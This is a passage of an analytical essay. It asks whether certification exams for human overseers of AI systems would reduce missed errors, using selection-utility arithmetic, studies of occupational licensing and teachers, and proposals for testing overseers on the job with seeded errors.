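Professional bodies have moved faster than lawmakers. The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, offers a certification called Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional. Its multiple-choice exam covers how AI works, the laws and frameworks that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, introduced credentials in AI audit and AI security management in 2025. Candidates for these must also pass a multiple-choice exam and already hold an established credential in auditing or security.

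These are sensible subjects for people who write an organisation's AI policy or inspect its controls. Someone who knows the law may notice that a hospital has given its radiologists no way to override the software. But the exams don't require candidates to find the errors in a long series of mostly correct outputs from a real system, so they measure neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate.

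Neither organisation seems to have published evidence that people with higher scores later catch more AI errors, which is what predictive validity would mean for an overseer. Professional bodies usually justify an exam by asking practitioners which tasks and knowledge their job involves. This helps keep out irrelevant questions, but it doesn't show that people who pass do the job better. The developers of the DeKalb County driving course also began with a careful analysis of what driving involves, but the course did not reduce crashes.

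Even if certified people caught more errors, it would be hard to show that the certificate was the reason. ISACA requires an earlier credential, so its candidates are already experienced professionals who might have outperformed others without studying AI. An employer could still use the certificate to choose among applicants for a governance job, but it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that someone has the competence Article 26 requires for checking a particular system.

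### Doubts among financial regulators

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had questioned whether companies should rely so heavily on individual overseers. The executives suggested that keeping someone accountable overall matters more.

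Accountability and checking can work together. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses thousands of loans, the employee who checks its decisions one at a time probably has no power to change the system. A senior manager accountable for the results can pay for a test of the overseers, reduce their workload or switch the system off. Green makes a similar argument for holding institutions responsible.

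But a manager who is accountable for errors still needs a way to find out about them. If the only information comes from overseers who miss most mistakes, the manager will believe the system works well until customers complain or losses appear. Accountability gives the manager a reason to measure what share of errors the overseers catch, whereas the AI Act, as it stands, would let the manager file the training certificates and wait for problems to appear.

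## What would a certificate have to do to reduce missed errors?

A certificate would greatly reduce missed errors only if it measured how well people catch errors in their ordinary work with a particular AI system. An exam that most candidates pass would help only slightly, even if it predicted performance about as well as good hiring tests do. A second reviewer would usually catch more errors, but would cost much more and block more correct outputs.

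### What a test can do by sorting people

Psychologists who study hiring have a formula for how much an employer gains by selecting people with a test. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, give a version in money that also subtracts the cost of testing. For detection rates, it becomes

average gain = validity × spread × average standard score of those who pass

Validity is the correlation between test scores and later detection rates. The spread is the standard deviation of detection rates among the candidates. A standard score is the number of standard deviations by which someone's test result exceeds the average candidate's. If scores follow a normal curve and 70% of candidates pass, those who pass have an average standard score of about 0.5.

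Suppose the candidates catch 60% of errors on average, like the invented overseer from earlier, with a spread of 12 percentage points. About two-thirds of them would catch between 48% and 72%. If the test has a validity of 0.3, the gain is

0.3 × 12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The average detection rate rises to about 61.8%, so a certified overseer catches about 12.4 of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs instead of 12, or one more error for every 2,800 outputs.

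A validity of 0.3 is realistic. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates average validities of 0.42 for structured interviews, 0.40 for job knowledge tests, 0.33 for work samples and 0.07 for years of experience. Tests designed for a specific job tended to have higher validity than general measures of ability or personality. But these figures are for overall job performance, and a test that predicts how managers rate overseers may not predict which overseers miss errors.

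The formula also measures the test's gain over choosing people at random. A hospital that already selects its overseers carefully would gain only from the increase in validity over its current method. Raising validity from 0.2 to 0.3 would add just 0.6 points.

### The comparison with a second reviewer

The employer could instead have a second person check every output and stop it if either reviewer objects.

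| Arrangement | Detection rate | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs stopped (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no test | 60% | 12.0 | 49 |
| Test with validity 0.3, 70% pass | 61.8% | 12.4 | 49 |
| Test with validity 0.5, 70% pass | 63.0% | 12.6 | 49 |
| Test with validity 0.3, 10% pass | 66.3% | 13.3 | 49 |
| Test with validity 0.5, 10% pass | 70.5% | 14.1 | 49 |
| Two untested reviewers, correlation 0.5 | 72% | 14.4 | 72 |
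| Two untested reviewers, independent | 84% | 16.8 | 96 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the test doesn't change the false alarm rate and that the two reviewers' false alarms are as correlated as their misses. If the reviewers are independent, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%.

Raising the pass mark helps more than moderately improving the test, but if only the top tenth pass, the employer needs ten candidates for every post. Even a perfect test with that pass mark would raise detection to only about 81%, below what two independent reviewers achieve.

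In practice, reviewers who see the same AI answer are unlikely to miss errors independently. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Still, two reviewers would catch fewer errors than one reviewer who had passed the first test in the table only if the correlation between the pair's misses exceeded about 0.9.

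About half of the independent pair's advantage comes from greater suspicion. A single overseer who became suspicious enough to stop 96 correct outputs would catch about 73% of the errors, with no gain in skill. An employer that can tolerate those false alarms should try making its overseer more suspicious before hiring anyone.

The test looks better when we consider how little time it takes. Suppose an overseer checks one output a minute for 1,600 hours a year, or 96,000 outputs. The 1.8-point gain would mean about 34 more errors caught each year. If the exam took two days, candidates would spend about 23 hours on it for each person who passed, or less than an hour per extra error caught. A second full-time reviewer would catch about 460 more errors, at about three and a half hours each. The test therefore brings a small improvement for little time, as long as it doesn't require an expensive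 course or create a shortage of staff.

### What occupational licences have done

Research on other jobs gives some idea of what happens when people need a credential to work. Most of it is about licences, which restrict the supply of workers more than voluntary certificates do.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studied jobs that some states license and others don't, such as electrician and dental assistant. It estimates that licensing raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cuts employment by 29%. Customers were willing to pay more for the work, which suggests that they thought it was better, but the extra amount they would pay covered only about 80% of the price increase.

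Kleiner and Soltas conclude that licensing these jobs does more harm than good. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic for AI oversight, because they assume the work affects only the worker and the customer. A missed error often harms someone who had no say in hiring the overseer, such as a patient or a child getting off a school bus. They also warn that their main findings don't apply to jobs that every state licenses, such as physician, and they think licensing those jobs may well be worthwhile.

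Studies that measure quality directly seldom find that stricter licensing improves it. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than a million requests for home services on an American website. Where licensing rules were stricter, fewer professionals bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. However, customers may not notice dangerous wiring, and Farronato and colleagues say their study might have missed rare but costly mistakes, which are the ones that matter most in AI oversight.

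Some American cities have required Uber drivers to hold a special licence on top of their ordinary one. *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) compared trips by drivers with and without the special licence, using passengers' ratings and electronic records of the driving. Uber assigns nearby drivers to passengers, so neither side had much chance to choose the other. The paper found no consistent evidence that licensing improved the trips. An earlier analysis of New York and New Jersey, summarised by the U.S. Department of Labor, found that drivers with the special licence got lower ratings but did better on safety indicators, so customer ratings can be a poor guide to safety.

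The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from midwifery. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that introduced midwifery laws at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. A licence probably helps most when some practitioners are dangerously bad and their clients can't tell, which could also be true of AI overseers.

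#### Teachers

In teaching, as in oversight, performance varies a lot and is hard to judge from a credential. In *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008) followed recently hired New York City teachers, many of whom lacked regular certification. In maths, students of certified and uncertified teachers made about the same progress. The gap between the best and worst quarters of elementary maths teachers was almost ten times as large as any gap associated with certification. Kane and colleagues conclude that teachers' results in their first two years predict their later performance better than their certificates do.

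*The Pandemic Learning Project* (Beach, King and Rotherham, 2025) reviews what happened when many states let new teachers start during the pandemic before they had met the usual requirements. Teachers who entered under New Jersey's one-year waiver later did worse on the licence tests than other new teachers, but their students did at least as well. In Massachusetts, students of teachers with emergency licences scored lower in maths and science than other students at the same school, mostly because of the second and third groups of teachers to enter. In Texas, which has loosened its rules much further, students of uncertified teachers fell one to six months behind.

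The first teachers to benefit from a waiver had often begun preparing before they knew about it. Later groups may have included people the old requirements would have discouraged. A licence can therefore affect who applies and how they prepare, even if test scores are a poor guide to who will teach well. Research on the first people to skip a requirement may miss most of these effects, as may have happened with Wisconsin's road test waiver.

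### When certified staff are scarce

If 30% of a company's overseers fail the test and it can't replace them, the others will each have 43% more outputs to check. Someone who had a minute for each output will have 42 seconds. If working faster lowers detection by two points, it will cancel the gain from the test with a validity of 0.3. A loss of that size is plausible, given how many more mistakes radiologists made when they doubled their pace.

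Beach and colleagues report that between 24% and 55% of prospective elementary teachers failed their first licence test, depending on the state. In one study, about a fifth of those who failed never tried again. An employer can avoid a shortage by introducing the test gradually and letting people who fail do other work while they practise. It could also pay more, but if every employer has to hire certified overseers at once, higher pay will at first mostly move them between companies.

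### Reasons for a credential beyond average skill

A credential could set a minimum standard, which may help more than the average gain suggests. The selection formula assumes that ability follows a normal curve, but some overseers may approve everything without looking. Suppose 5% of overseers catch no errors and the average across all overseers is 60%. Removing that 5% would raise the average to about 63%, a larger gain than the 1.8 points from the ordinary test. But an examination might not identify these people, because they could pay attention for a day and stop afterwards.

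A credential could also help overseers refuse an employer's instructions. A doctor who refuses to sign off on unsafe treatment can point to professional duties, and any licensed replacement will have the same duties. A certificate from a private course gives an overseer no such protection. A credential would help someone like the advisors in the Polish job centres only if the law forbade employers from punishing justified refusals or a professional body defended the people who made them.

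Finally, an issuer can take a credential away after misconduct. Companies can already remove people from their own workforce. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance*, Uber warns drivers with low ratings and may remove those who don't improve. But someone one company removes can apply to another, and the contractor who admitted to deliberately picking the worst AI answers had worked for several. A shared register would make it harder for people removed for misconduct to find the same work elsewhere. It would also need a fair appeals process, because an employer could use it to threaten people who stop too many outputs.

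### False reassurance and blame

A credential can do harm by making managers trust the overseers too much. In the invented case, the test with a validity of 0.3 reduces missed errors from 8 to about 7.6 per 1,000 outputs. If the certificates reassure the employer enough to accept a system that is wrong 2.1% of the time instead of 2%, missed errors go back up to about 8. Hardly any manager would notice such a small change in the system.

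Certificates can also shift blame onto overseers. After an accident, an employer could use the certificate to argue that the overseer knew how to catch the error, even if the overseer had only 15 seconds to look at it. This would worsen the problem Green describes. It could also discourage good people from taking the job, or lead overseers to stop anything that looks remotely risky.

### A certificate built on the evidence

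A useful certificate would cover one task with one AI system. Langer and colleagues point out that someone who watches autonomous vehicles may need to stay alert for long periods, while someone who checks hiring decisions may need training in ethical reasoning. An employer would learn little about either skill from a single certificate in "AI oversight". A hospital could instead certify a radiologist to check head scans with a particular product.

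The certification test should count the errors people catch, since people can look diligent and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that did tasks for them. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they found far more defects on some tasks than on others.

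A certification test would also have to count false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure whether people catch errors, leave correct output alone, and know which decisions are theirs to make.

#### Seeded errors in ordinary work

The best way to measure detection is on the job, using seeded errors that overseers don't know are coming. If candidates differ as much as in the invented case, and the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, scores on 20 seeded errors would correlate at about 0.75 with true detection rates. Removing the lowest-scoring 30% would then raise average detection to about 64.5%, compared with 61.8% using the ordinary exam. This is the same idea as judging teachers by their first two years in the classroom. Testing on the job also lets the employer find people who were careful only on exam day.

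The test's main weakness is that its errors may not be realistic, which was also the problem with the planted threats in airport screening. The employer could collect real mistakes by having two specialists independently work through a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. Even then, the test would cover only mistakes that somebody had already found.

#### Renewal and removal

Overseers should have to renew the certificate when the system changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed that an AI agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct if it passed certain automated tests. Habits like these might work with one version of an agent and fail with the next. If the system changes every month, retesting everyone each time may cost too much. The employer could test a sample of overseers on typical mistakes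 from the new version, and retest the rest only if the sample did worse than before.

No one should lose their certificate over a single bad score. An ordinary overseer who catches 60% of errors in the long run has about a 6% chance of catching 8 or fewer out of 20. If the employer tested such overseers every month and anyone who scored that low lost their certificate, about half of them would lose it within a year through bad luck. A low score should lead to feedback and a larger test. The issuer should revoke the certificate only after repeated failures or clear misconduct.

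The certificate should also set conditions for the employer. It could cap the number of cases an overseer reviews per hour, and require that overseers have access to the original scan or file and the power to stop an output. If the employer broke these conditions, the certificate would lapse and the employer could not use it as a defence. An outside body would have to check compliance, because a company that certifies its own staff has an incentive to set an easy test and ignore its own breaches.

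### Why a trial is feasible

Researchers could test whether preparing for such a certificate improves oversight with far fewer people than they need for a trial of driver education. To compare two groups, each needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

observations, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The number 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of finding one by chance when none exists.

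Detecting a fall in crashes from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 drivers in each group, more than twice as many as in the DeKalb trial. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 60% to 65% takes only about 1,500 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. It takes fewer observations because the difference in rates is larger, and fewer people because each overseer can make many judgements, while each driver provides only one outcome.

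Judgements by the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. Researchers correct for this by multiplying the total by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of judgements per person and ρ measures how similar they are. A spread of 12 points between people corresponds to a ρ of about 0.06. If each overseer judges 20 seeded errors, the trial needs about 3,100 judgements from roughly 160 people in each group. Adding more errors per person helps only up to a point, because the trial would always need at least about 90 people in each group.

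At one output a minute, an overseer could review 1,000 outputs containing 20 seeded errors in about 17 hours. Several hospitals or one large company could therefore run the trial within a few weeks, choosing at random who takes the training first. Each person would also judge nearly 1,000 correct outputs, enough to see whether the training had mainly made people more suspicious.

A 1.8-point gain from sorting people would be much harder to detect this way, requiring about 11,500 judgements in each group even before the correction for repeated judgements. But an employer can check a test's predictive validity without comparing two groups. It could test all its overseers, let everyone work regardless of their scores, and see whether those with higher scores later caught more seeded errors. If each overseer saw 20 seeded errors, about 150 overseers would probably be enough to tell a validity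 of 0.3 from zero. A second person should check the outputs in the meantime, since some of the overseers would have failed the test.
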